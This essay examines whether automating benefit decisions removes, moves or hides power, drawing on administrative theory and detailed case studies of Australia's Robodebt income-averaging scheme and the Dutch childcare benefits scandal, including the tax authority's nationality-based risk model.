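# Does handing resource allocation to software remove power or hide who holds it?

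## What it means for software to take over an official's decision

Governments hand out much of what they spend one case at a time. Someone applies for a pension, a student grant, hours of home care or a public contract, and an official decides whether the application meets the rules and how much to award. Over the past sixty years, agencies have passed more and more of this work to computers, which at first stored files and printed letters, and later calculated entitlements, flagged suspicious claims and issued the decisions themselves. Ministers often defend the change as a way to take bias, bribery or politics out of the decision. Critics reply that the choices remain and are just harder to trace to anyone. This argument about where power goes when an official stops deciding began before computers existed.

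Dutch student grants show the change within a single programme. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe a department whose officials knew most of their applicants, sometimes telephoned them to ask how they were doing, and had great freedom in setting the amount. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department refused a student who arrived by car, reasoning that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. If the same student applied thirty years later, a clerk would type in his form and the computer would print a refusal because his parents' recorded income was above the limit. He would get no grant either time, but the second time no official would have judged whether he needed one.

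### Removed, moved or hidden

One answer is that automation removes power, because an official with no choice to make cannot favour or punish a student applying for aid. Another is that automation moves power to the people who picked the income limit and decided which year's income would stand for what the family can afford now. Together, they make the decision the official used to make. The bleakest answer is that automation hides power. Somebody still chooses, but the student cannot find out who or hold them responsible, and the clerk who answers the telephone can truthfully tell him that she had nothing to do with it.

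Software does sometimes remove an official's power. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Then cameras and a central computer took over, with a fixed fine for each offence, and according to Bovens and Zouridis the law no longer allowed a reduction even for a missing sign. Nobody in the executive could be lenient any more, but the legislature still set the fines. Most claims that software has taken the politics out of something need the same qualification, that someone still decides the rule even when nobody decides the individual case.

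Power can move openly, as when a parliament writes a benefit formula into a statute, the agency publishes the steps of the calculation and a minister defends it. Power can also stay with the same people but be hidden, even when no computer is involved. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) gives the example of American veterans' hospitals, whose rules barred doctors from treating outpatients unless the patient was about to be admitted. Few of the patients listed as awaiting admission were ever admitted. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient care openly, the list at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 people moved straight from it to the new programme. Lipsky infers that the doctors had been treating whom they saw fit all along, under the pretence that these patients were about to be admitted.

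Software can remove an official's power and hide who holds it at the same time. The designers of the Dutch student finance system built one reading of the travel expense rules into the program, which an administrative court later rejected. Until somebody sued, a student who saw only the amount on the letter had little way of knowing that another reading existed or that anyone had chosen between them. The distinction matters for remedies because publishing the rule helps with hidden power but doesn't help a claimant whose problem is that the official she deals with can no longer make an exception.

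### Discretion, depoliticization and contestability

The head of the grants department had discretion. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, finds that the word has many facets across law and other disciplines. The sense that matters for automation is an official's authority to choose among lawful outcomes in an individual case. An official who makes an unlawful payment in return for a bribe is not using discretion, though having discretion makes such payments easy to hide.

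Officials can keep their discretion even under detailed rules. Lipsky observed that welfare regulations could be so long and contradictory that staff could only enforce them selectively. He also argued that discretion survives attempts to abolish it because many situations are too complicated to reduce to a set format, the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality, and discretion helps front-line officials, the caseworkers and clerks who deal with claimants, to respect their own work. Software gives the rule-maker far more control over these officials. The rule-maker is whoever sets the criteria, weights, thresholds or instructions that the software applies, and may be a minister, a budget office, a department or a private vendor.

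Depoliticization means presenting or arranging a choice about who gets what so that it no longer looks political. In *Governing by Numbers*, the sociologist Nikolas Rose points to the formulas that divide grants among local authorities and the indices that determine when pensions rise. He argues that such numbers are presented as "automatic technical mechanisms" for making judgements. But whoever chooses the index is also deciding how well pensioners live. Depoliticization is not always deceptive. A fixed formula can stop a minister from rewarding friendly districts, and voters may reasonably want that. But they can only want it knowingly if they can see that somebody chose the formula.

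Contestability is the extent to which a person affected by a decision can learn its basis, challenge it and get it changed. A system can fail on any one of these even if it seems to do well on the others. Dutch drivers who received an automated fine had a right to appeal to the public prosecutor. But the agency that collected the fines at first left its telephone number off the notice, because its managers thought the public should not be able to contact it.

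### Rules, risk scores and the stage at which software acts

The student grant program was a rule-based system, meaning software that applies rules written by people, such as paying a student a set amount if the parents earn less than a certain figure. Bovens and Zouridis note that laws with this if/then form translate easily into code, while laws that list interests for an official to weigh do not. A patient person with the rule and the facts could check the result by hand.

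A risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. Agencies usually derive it from patterns in past cases and use it to choose whom to investigate. It does not measure entitlement, so a claimant who is owed the full amount may still score high because she resembles people whose earlier claims contained errors.

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are wrong, and staff to check 5,000. If it picked claims at random, it would find about 100 of the wrong ones. Now suppose software scores every claim, and 1,000 of the wrong claims are among the 5,000 with the highest scores. By checking those 5,000, the agency would find ten times as many wrong claims, and a manager would be foolish to ignore that improvement. The agency would also investigate 4,000 people with correct claims and miss 1,000 wrong claims. These results depend on the scores and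 on people's choices about how many claims to check and which past errors to use as examples for the software.

Selecting a case for investigation is formally separate from deciding it. The score allocates only scrutiny if an investigator then reads the file with an open mind, but it largely decides the case if the agency stops payment during the investigation or the investigator treats a high score as evidence of guilt. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output when other evidence should raise doubt, makes the second outcome more likely. Bovens and Zouridis cite an early Dutch study of legal decisions in which most errors arose where software gave civil servants incomplete support and they relied on it too heavily. Zouridis, Van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended the pair's account to organisations that use data science to direct resources and choose where to intervene,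 a category that includes scoring.

### From the administration of things to the system designer

People have long hoped that administration might replace rule. In *Anti-Dühring*, written in the 1870s, Engels predicted that once social classes disappeared, the state would die out and the "administration of things" would replace the government of persons. *The Administration of Things*, a history of the phrase, traces the idea to the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who in the 1820s wanted laws drawn from the nature of society to replace the arbitrary will of both kings and peoples. Comte thought this was a job for experts, while Engels assumed workers could manage it. The history also quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who objected in 1958 that only where people agree on ends are the remaining questions technical ones, fit for experts or machines. People disagree about how much a student's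 parents should pay, and better arithmetic will not resolve that disagreement.

In *Bureaucracy*, written early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described an administration that already worked somewhat like a program. Officials followed calculable rules "without regard for persons", and the more completely they shut out love and hatred, the better the administration ran. Weber thought that equality before the law required this, but that it served the propertyless badly because they often wanted justice fitted to their circumstances. He also observed that such an administration will work for anybody who gains control of it, so an occupying enemy need only change the top officials. Impersonal procedure describes how an office treats the people below it, not who commands it. Weber added that bureaucracies like to keep their knowledge and intentions secret.

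In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) gave an extreme version of the worry that power gets hidden. She called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", a system of bureaus in which no person can be held responsible, and considered it the most tyrannical form of government because nobody is left to answer for what it does. In an essay from the same period, which The New York Review of Books reprinted in 2013, she insisted that rule by Nobody "is not no-rule", since people remain subject to it and have no one to argue with. Her description is probably too strong for most automated systems, where a minister approved the scheme and a department or vendor wrote the code. Usually a responsible person exists but the claimant cannot reach them, which is still a bad situation but easier to fix than having no one responsible.

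Lipsky argued that the decisions and routines of front-line staff effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature intended. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* objects that his analysis gives too little attention to managers, who have significant discretion themselves and shape the discretion of those below them. This objection is stronger when decisions are automated, because buying and configuring software is largely a manager's job.

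The historian Theodore Porter argues that officials give up judgement for calculation when others distrust them. He makes this case in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), which restates the argument of his book *Trust in Numbers*. His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams. From 1936 the law required the Corps to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. Members of Congress who wanted dams for their districts did not examine the calculations closely, but railways and electricity companies did. Then the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, fought for more than a decade over a dam on the Kings River in California, because they counted its benefits differently and got different answers. Fights like this led to uniform rules and brought in outside economists to apply them. The economists gained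 a place close to power because everyone assumed that they were only calculating. Porter calls this "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". It explains how power can move to new holders and be hidden at the same time, since their influence depends on seeming to have none.

Bovens and Zouridis applied these ideas to computerisation. The Dutch agency they studied installed its first machines in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s its officials only accepted or rejected what the computer proposed. A new law in 1986 replaced the officials with staff who processed forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. After a reorganisation around 1996 these staff began to disappear too, as students entered their own data and the system was linked to the tax authorities' records. Discretion passed to the people who define vague terms, turn statutes into decision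 trees and choose which databases to join. Bovens and Zouridis call these people the equivalents of the old street-level officials, and observe that no explicit debate about the change took place. They limit the claim to large agencies that process routine legal cases, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow.

### The case for automation

The old department had faults too. Its officials paid a girl less because she could sew. A program that uses income and ignores cars treats two students with the same income alike, whatever the day or office. The study that found over-reliance on partial software also found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where the software supported them fully. Lipsky, who did not want to hand people over to machines, recorded that service agencies consistently favoured some clients over others in violation of their own regulations.

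Software should reduce bribery, because a clerk who cannot change the outcome has no favorable decision to sell. Evidence from India, where biometric payments reduced the money lost between the treasury and the recipient, shows that this can work. Corruption may move with the power to whoever enters the facts or writes the criteria, but there are fewer such people, and investigators know where to look.

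A parliament can also debate and vote on an income limit, knowing its cost and how many people it excludes, which it can't do with a caseworker's habits. Porter makes a similar point about tax. Experts who assessed each citizen's fair share might conceivably do better than the tax code, but their assessments would differ from place to place and people would soon suspect abuse.

These arguments are strong, but they all concern how faithfully an agency applies a rule, not whether the rule is good. A mistake in the program affects everyone it covers, not just one caseworker's clients, as happened with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts automatically. Bovens and Zouridis add that excessive rigidity is a form of arbitrariness, since it treats people in different circumstances alike. The argument from debate also depends on somebody publishing the rule in a form that others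 can follow, which is harder for a risk score than for an income limit.

### Five questions to ask of any system

Whether power has been removed, moved or hidden in a given case depends on facts about particular people and offices. The answers to five questions provide those facts.

1. Who sets the rule? The answer has to include whoever turned the statute into code, as the travel expense case shows.
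2. Who can change it? A legislature may own the formula while only a vendor is able to alter the program.
3. Who can depart from it in one case? This is the question of override, meaning authority to replace or stop the software's result. Bovens and Zouridis wanted hardship clauses for people whose circumstances the program does not provide for.
4. Who can see how it works? Claimants need the basis of their own decision. An audit, which examines a system across many cases whether or not anyone complained, needs much more. Bovens and Zouridis proposed putting the decision trees themselves on the internet.
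5. Who answers for errors? An appeal, in which someone else re-examines a decision at the affected person's request, may correct one student's grant and leave the faulty line of code in place for the rest. Somebody has to be responsible for the line of code as well, and in 2002 Bovens and Zouridis were still asking to whom its designers were accountable.

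## Robodebt: Australia's automated welfare debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared people's tax records with the earnings they had reported and demanded money from those whose figures did not match. The rule at its centre was a single division that anybody could check by hand. It was also unlawful, and government officials had warned of this in writing before the scheme began. The Federal Court judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, records that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. (All amounts are in Australian dollars.)

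### How a year's pay became a debt

Australian law ties benefits to what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings each fortnight, but the department used annual totals from tax data. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, the software spread each annual total evenly over 26 fortnights. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person for evidence that they had not under-reported their earnings. If they didn't reply, or couldn't prove it, the department calculated a debt and demanded repayment. It could then take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

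A simplified case shows how this method, called income averaging, goes wrong. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims no benefits. Then she loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above $150. She truthfully reports that she has no earnings, so she owes the government nothing. But the software divides her $20,800 pay for the year by 26 to get $800 a fortnight. That is $650 over the threshold, which would reduce her benefit by $325 a fortnight.

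| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,600 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit that averaging implies | none claimed | $175 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | $325 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $325 × 13 = $4,225. A 10 per cent penalty, which the scheme could add automatically, would raise it to $4,647.50.

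Averaging can also miss a real debt. Suppose someone on the same benefit all year earned $300 a fortnight for half the year and hid it. She would owe $75 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $975 in total. But her income averaged over the year would be $150 a fortnight, and the software would calculate no debt.

Few recipients had the steady pay that averaging assumes. The policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). He reported in The Conversation that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over the year. Most of the others had periods when their fortnightly income differed from their average by more than $200. Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had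 worked full time for six months and then stopped to study. The department spread her wages over the whole year, including the months when she was claiming a student benefit.

### The checks that the department removed

Australian welfare agencies had used income averaging for decades before 2015 as a last resort, after an experienced compliance officer had reviewed the evidence, spoken to the recipient and asked the employer for details. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this older practice had apparently overestimated few people's incomes and drawn few complaints, if any. The new scheme kept the averaging but dropped most of the work that had made it tolerable. The first change on the Royal Commission's list, which Self-Employed Australia reproduces, is that the department decided to raise debts from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed.

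The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, an officer had to establish whether a debt existed and could use legal powers to get information from employers. Now recipients had to show that they owed nothing, without those powers and sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, since the claims went back to the 2010–11 tax year. Someone who never saw the letter could end up with a debt just as easily as someone who had cheated. Replying did not always help. In Senate inquiry testimony reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022), a shift worker on three different rates of pay said that Centrelink, the department's benefits service, had told them to guess each fortnight's earnings and then raised a huge debt because the guesses were off. The worker said that sending in payslips "didn't change a thing".

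The department wanted the change because it had far more mismatches than its staff could review. In November 2014 one of its managers wrote that the latest year's tax data had flagged 260,000 people, while the department could review about 30,000. She proposed investigating the riskiest cases in the traditional way and putting everyone else through the automated process. An agency that uses risk scores to direct its investigators normally leaves low-scoring people alone, but Human Services planned to send them automated demands, so the people it had least reason to suspect would get the least careful examination.

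Staff had some idea of what averaging would do to the debts. An internal analysis from late November 2014 found an overpayment in 94 per cent of the cases it tested for 2010–11, but this proves little by itself because the department had already picked these people out for mismatched records. Another internal document recorded that averaging made the debts about 13 per cent larger. One of the department's lawyers had worried about accuracy and suggested that letters refer to a possible debt without giving an amount. Jason Ryman, a director who was developing the proposal, replied to colleagues that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

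### What Cabinet did not learn

A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. When Human Services raised the idea in October 2014, two Social Services officials thought it was terrible but did not tell their counterparts. One of them then asked colleagues for advice. On 7 November a policy official answered that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that the government could not defend such debts in a tribunal or court, particularly when it had the power to ask employers for the real figures. On 18 December a lawyer in the department gave formal advice in a single, more cautious sentence, saying that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The Christmas break had begun by then, and nobody told Human Services the conclusion until the new year.

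Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services that month. He soon described himself in an interview as a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and he asked Human Services for ways to protect the integrity of the welfare system. In February 2015 Human Services sent him and the Minister for Human Services a memo with several proposals, including the averaging scheme. The memo said that Social Services believed the scheme needed new legislation. On 20 February Morrison signed it, agreeing that the two departments should develop the proposal and the legal changes together.

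The warning was gone by 3 March. Officials drafted a paper for Cabinet that did not mention averaging. They wrote that no legislation was necessary and that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Cabinet's spending committee approved it on 25 March. The government expected the package to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this scheme.

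Social Services had stopped objecting because it believed that Human Services had given up on averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of payment integrity, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew that automatic averaging would be central to it. Cabinet formally set the rule, but the Royal Commission observed, in a passage that Beach quotes, that a reader of the paper without further knowledge could not have realised that the scheme involved averaging.

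### How the scheme survived its critics

The scheme began as a pilot in 2015. By the end of 2016 Human Services was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ, and newspapers were reporting on the people who received them. People could dispute a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. The tribunal repeatedly refused to accept an average as proof of a debt, and on 8 March 2017 it ruled explicitly that the method was unlawful.

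The department did not appeal, and it did not apply the ruling to anyone else. An appeal would have forced it to defend averaging at a higher level, where a loss would have been harder to ignore. By accepting individual losses, it could cancel those debts and keep dividing everyone else's pay by 26. Outsiders had trouble seeing the pattern because the tribunal had no accessible system for publishing these first-level decisions. The Royal Commission later asked the government to create one.

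The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, had a better chance of stopping the scheme. He opened an investigation in January 2017 and asked Social Services for its legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, left the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first reply. In its second reply, the department said that the advice had concerned a different proposal, and that it had dropped its demand for legislation after Human Services changed how it planned to use averaging. Wilson knew that these statements were misleading.

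Accounts of the Ombudsman's April 2017 report differ. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says it found that the scheme met legal and policy requirements, while LSJ, following the Royal Commission, says its findings did not deal with legality. Either way, the illegality stayed hidden, and the government could cite an independent inquiry when critics attacked the scheme. The Royal Commission also blamed weaknesses in the Ombudsman's own procedures.

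Ministers also discouraged criticism. Alan Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services in 2016, used information about individual recipients in the media to distract from complaints about the scheme. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of his power, especially because many of the people affected depended on his department for their livelihood.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging process were unlawful. By then Amato had brought her case to the Federal Court. The government conceded the case, so it never had to defend in open court the method it had used for four years. In November it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income.

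### Refunds and settlements

A group of recipients had started a class action on 19 November 2019. The government agreed to refund what it had collected through averaging and to cancel the remaining debts, and in 2021 a court approved a settlement of about $112 million on top of the refunds. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had not seen when they settled. Two claimants sought to reopen the case to accuse officials of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official knowingly or recklessly acts unlawfully and harms someone.

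That led to a second settlement, which Beach approved on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal fees and administration. People who lost money to an averaged debt can take a fixed $1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show the demand caused them loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which caps compensation for psychiatric illness at $50,000. If a debt contributed to someone's death, people close to them who became mentally ill as a result can also claim.

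People get nothing if they answered the letter with their own pay details and the department calculated their debts from those details. Some objected that they had suffered the same anguish, but the department had never raised a debt against them based on averaged income, and Beach considered their exclusion fair.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to almost that amount, so the figure seems to include debts that the government cancelled before anyone paid them. Refunds and settlements alone come to about $1.4 billion. About 125,000 people will share the new compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt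 class action settlement* listed fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and individually assessed payments from mid-2028. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that funded the lawsuit has gone to the appeals court over its share.

The money comes from public funds, and no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance. Beach thought that if the claimants had proved misfeasance by individual officials, holding the government liable would have been "smooth sailing".

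### Two inquiries into who was responsible

The Royal Commission described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reported that Commissioner Holmes was dismayed by the "dishonesty and collusion" that had hidden the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had just begun work.

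The new body initially decided in 2024 to take no action. After complaints, an independent inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and recommended an investigation, which deputy commissioner Kylie Kilgour carried out. Her report appeared in March 2026, more than eleven years after the first written warning.

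Kilgour found that two of the six, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by misleading Social Services in 2015 and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. She was not satisfied that Withnell had meant to mislead Cabinet, because colleagues might have persuaded him by then that the scheme needed no legislation. She found no corrupt conduct by the other four: Morrison; Kathryn Campbell, who had headed Human Services; Annette Musolino, its chief lawyer; and Catherine Halbert, a senior official at Social Services.

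Kilgour referred nobody to prosecutors. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a finding of corruption requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. The most damaging evidence was Withnell and Wilson's testimony at her hearings, and the law that made them answer questions there also bars prosecutors from using the answers against them. The hearings probably established more of the truth than a criminal trial would have, but they also made a trial impractical.

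The two inquiries disagree most sharply about Morrison. The Royal Commission said he had read in February that the scheme needed legislation, but "chose not to inquire" why the March paper said the opposite without explanation. It concluded that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Kilgour did not accept that he should have realised the paper was misleading. She wrote that ministers were expected to rely on their departments' advice, and she blamed the departments, particularly Social Services, for not telling him that the law had to change.

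Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as a rejection of the case against him. He said that officials had conceived the scheme, that it started after he had left the portfolio, and that the Cabinet submission had included a pilot to catch problems. The Royal Commission had dismissed as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials told him of an established practice, but he pointed out that Kilgour had confirmed the older practice of averaging as a last resort. He expressed sympathy for the people affected and said that history would have been very different if Social Services had not withheld its advice that the scheme needed legislation.

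That last claim is hard to reconcile with the February memo, which gave Morrison Social Services' view. His better argument is that the objection had disappeared by March, and a busy minister might assume that his officials had solved the problem. The inquiries also applied different tests, and Morrison could pass Kilgour's but fail the Royal Commission's. Kilgour had to decide whether he had been dishonest or acted in bad faith, while the Royal Commission asked whether he had met a minister's duty to give Cabinet accurate information. Three months after Kilgour's report, Beach still called the scheme "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility".

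### Did the algorithm do it?

The Robodebt software worked as its designers intended. It did not learn from data or estimate anyone's likelihood of fraud. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of a rigid set of business rules that would stay in place until people changed them. The official who warned in November 2014 that the debts could be wrong had worked this out from a description of the method, before the scheme was running. The later concealment took place in a Cabinet paper, in replies to the Ombudsman and in the handling of tribunal defeats, and a department could have done all of it without automation.

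Software still made a difference, because it let the department issue false debts with little staff work. An officer who opened the file of the woman in the example would have seen that her wages stopped before her benefits began. The department had too few staff to check everyone that way, so it had left most mismatches alone. Automation let it act on them without examining them. Officers lost the power to notice such errors and depart from the average, and the managers who designed the process gained control over hundreds of thousands of cases.

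The Royal Commission made two recommendations directly about automation. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions that would give people a clear route to review, require departments to explain in plain language how their systems work, and let independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit such systems, including for fairness and bias. The first recommendation could have exposed Robodebt early, since any welfare lawyer who saw the division by 26 could have compared it with the statute. But the Commission asked the government only to "consider" these changes, so the government could accept both recommendations without changing anything. Australia has since introduced an aged care algorithm that assessors may not override, and it did so without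 following these recommendations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* deals with possibly unlawful cancellations of welfare payments.

Published code would not have revealed the 2014 advice, so the Royal Commission also made recommendations about what officials tell each other. Budget proposals would have to state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the question. Department heads would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on responses to the Ombudsman.

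Responding to Kilgour's report, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek said in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report* that the government had accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The Royal Commission listed 57. The only one without a number would repeal section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act and stop the government from keeping a document secret merely because it is a Cabinet document.

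## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay benefits, often over a small mistake in their paperwork, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The practice developed in the years after the benefit began in 2005 and lasted until 2019. Some families lost their homes, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The debts were so large because officials chose a harsh reading of the law and judges upheld it for years. Many accounts blame a racist algorithm. The tax authority did use a discriminatory model, but it only picked applications for staff to check, whereas the Robodebt software calculated people's debts.

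### From advance payment to debt

The benefit pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it covered a third of the costs for high-income families and up to 96 per cent for low-income ones, so the poorest parents had the most to pay back if something went wrong. The Ministry of Social Affairs set the conditions, and the tax authority, part of the Ministry of Finance, paid the money in advance and checked later. Until 2011 the authority's computer system was so poor that a check could come five years after the award, according to the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the first of two parliamentary inquiries.

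In spring 2013 the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had collected Dutch housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. Frans Weekers, the junior minister in charge of the tax authority, promised tougher checks and warned parliament that honest people might have to wait longer for their money. The authority received €25 million for the extra work, on the understanding that it would earn the money back every year by cutting incorrect awards. This gave managers a financial reason to find errors, and they ran the benefits department on that basis until 2019.

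A parent could get into trouble at several points, and software played a part in only some of them.

| Step | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Advance payment | Parents got money before anyone had checked their claim | Parliament, in the benefits law |
| Risk score | Software ranked applications by how likely they were to be wrong | The staff who built and trained the model |
| Manual review | An official asked for documents and could hold back payment | Individual officials |
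| Group investigation | The tax authority stopped payments to all the clients of a suspected childcare provider | An anti-fraud team and senior officials |
| Full recovery | A parent with one error had to repay the benefit for the whole year | The tax authority, with the approval of the highest administrative court |
| Refusal of a payment plan | A parent labelled as fraudulent had to repay everything within two years | Officials who handled the debts |

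Perhaps few parents went through every step. A mother whose childcare centre came under suspicion could lose her benefit whatever her risk score, since the tax authority said it did not use the model to choose these group cases, though staff sometimes looked up the parents' scores to add to a tip they had already received.

### How the model scored applications

Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax authority introduced the model in 2013 and trained it on past applications known to be correct or incorrect. The model used a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Training produced a scorecard that gave each indicator a value, and the values for an application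 added up to a risk score between 0 and 1. Every month the software scored all new applications and changes to existing ones, and staff manually checked the 100 with the highest scores.

The official who received one of these applications could not see which indicators had raised its score, so he did not know why the software had selected it and could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. This makes automation bias more likely. During the review, the tax authority could withhold the new payment and ask the parent for documents. If the official was satisfied, the parent received the money with any arrears. Amnesty International describes the immediate effect of selection as a suspension of benefits, but the data protection authority found only that selection could delay a payment.

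One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreign citizenship raised the score, although the director of the benefits department said it was never enough by itself to produce a high score. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. The scorecards show that the indicator was used from at least March 2016 until October 2018. The tax authority then dropped it because retraining had shown it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had decided it was unfair.

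Foreign parents qualify for the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, so citizenship is somewhat relevant to a claim. But the model did not use residence status, so it raised the score of every foreign applicant, including those living there lawfully. The data protection authority pointed out that the tax authority could have used an indicator that combined nationality with residence status. It concluded that the citizenship indicator was unlawful and discriminated by nationality, but did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination.

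The tax authority also kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which it did not need. When the data protection authority first asked about this in 2017, the tax authority replied that it held no such data and did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. Almost two years later the director admitted the answer had been wrong or incomplete. The junior minister for finance accepted the report's conclusions, as the Tweede Kamer's later *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) confirms. The IT magazine Computable reported a fine of €2.75 million.

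### Searches by nationality and group investigations

Officials also used nationality without the model. In January 2014 they requested a list of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, and found 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. The search began with a tip about 120 to 150 tax returns with false deductions for charitable gifts, sent from a single internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. Investigators suspected that somebody was exploiting the Ghanaians in whose names the returns were filed. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish why a tip about at most 150 people had led to a search of more than 6,000. The officials' own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse.

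A month later they listed all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013, because two identity numbers from an old fraud case had become active again. They considered 246 of them risky and decided to send them letters. The tax authority also routinely looked up parents' nationalities in other fraud inquiries until June 2019. The data protection authority found these searches discriminatory too, and saw no evidence that nationality had ever helped to uncover organised fraud. Removing the citizenship indicator from the model would not have prevented any of these searches.

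Other parents came under suspicion because of the childcare provider they had chosen. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to find organisers of large-scale fraud. When the team suspected a provider, officials could stop the benefits of all its clients before looking at any individual file. They called this an "80/20" approach, assuming that 80 per cent of the parents in such a group were in the wrong, but the parliamentary committee found no figures to support this. In the best-known case, CAF 11, the tax authority pursued several hundred families even after investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the provider.

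The Ministry of Social Affairs had a similar plan. It wanted to cut off the income of bad childminding agencies and force them out of business by stopping the benefits of parents whose records contained errors. The project proposal called these parents fraudsters, while noting that most agencies had inaccurate contracts or timesheets.

### The all-or-nothing rule

Suppose a mother spends €12,500 a year on childcare and receives a benefit of €10,000, which covers 80 per cent. She has to pay the remaining €2,500 herself but can document only €2,000 of it. If the tax authority recovered only the undocumented €500, she would owe that amount. If it recalculated the benefit as 80 per cent of the €12,000 she could prove, she would be entitled to €9,600 and owe €400. The all-or-nothing approach, which a missing signature could also trigger, left her owing the whole €10,000, although she had already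 spent it on childcare.

The law did not explicitly require the tax authority to reduce the benefit to zero when parents had not paid their own contribution. In 2009 it asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could. He advised it to judge each case on its merits and saw room for a partial benefit, but said a case could be made for the strict option. The tax authority chose the strict option, four years before the model came into use, because it regarded these parents as fraudsters. It later applied the same approach to administrative errors.

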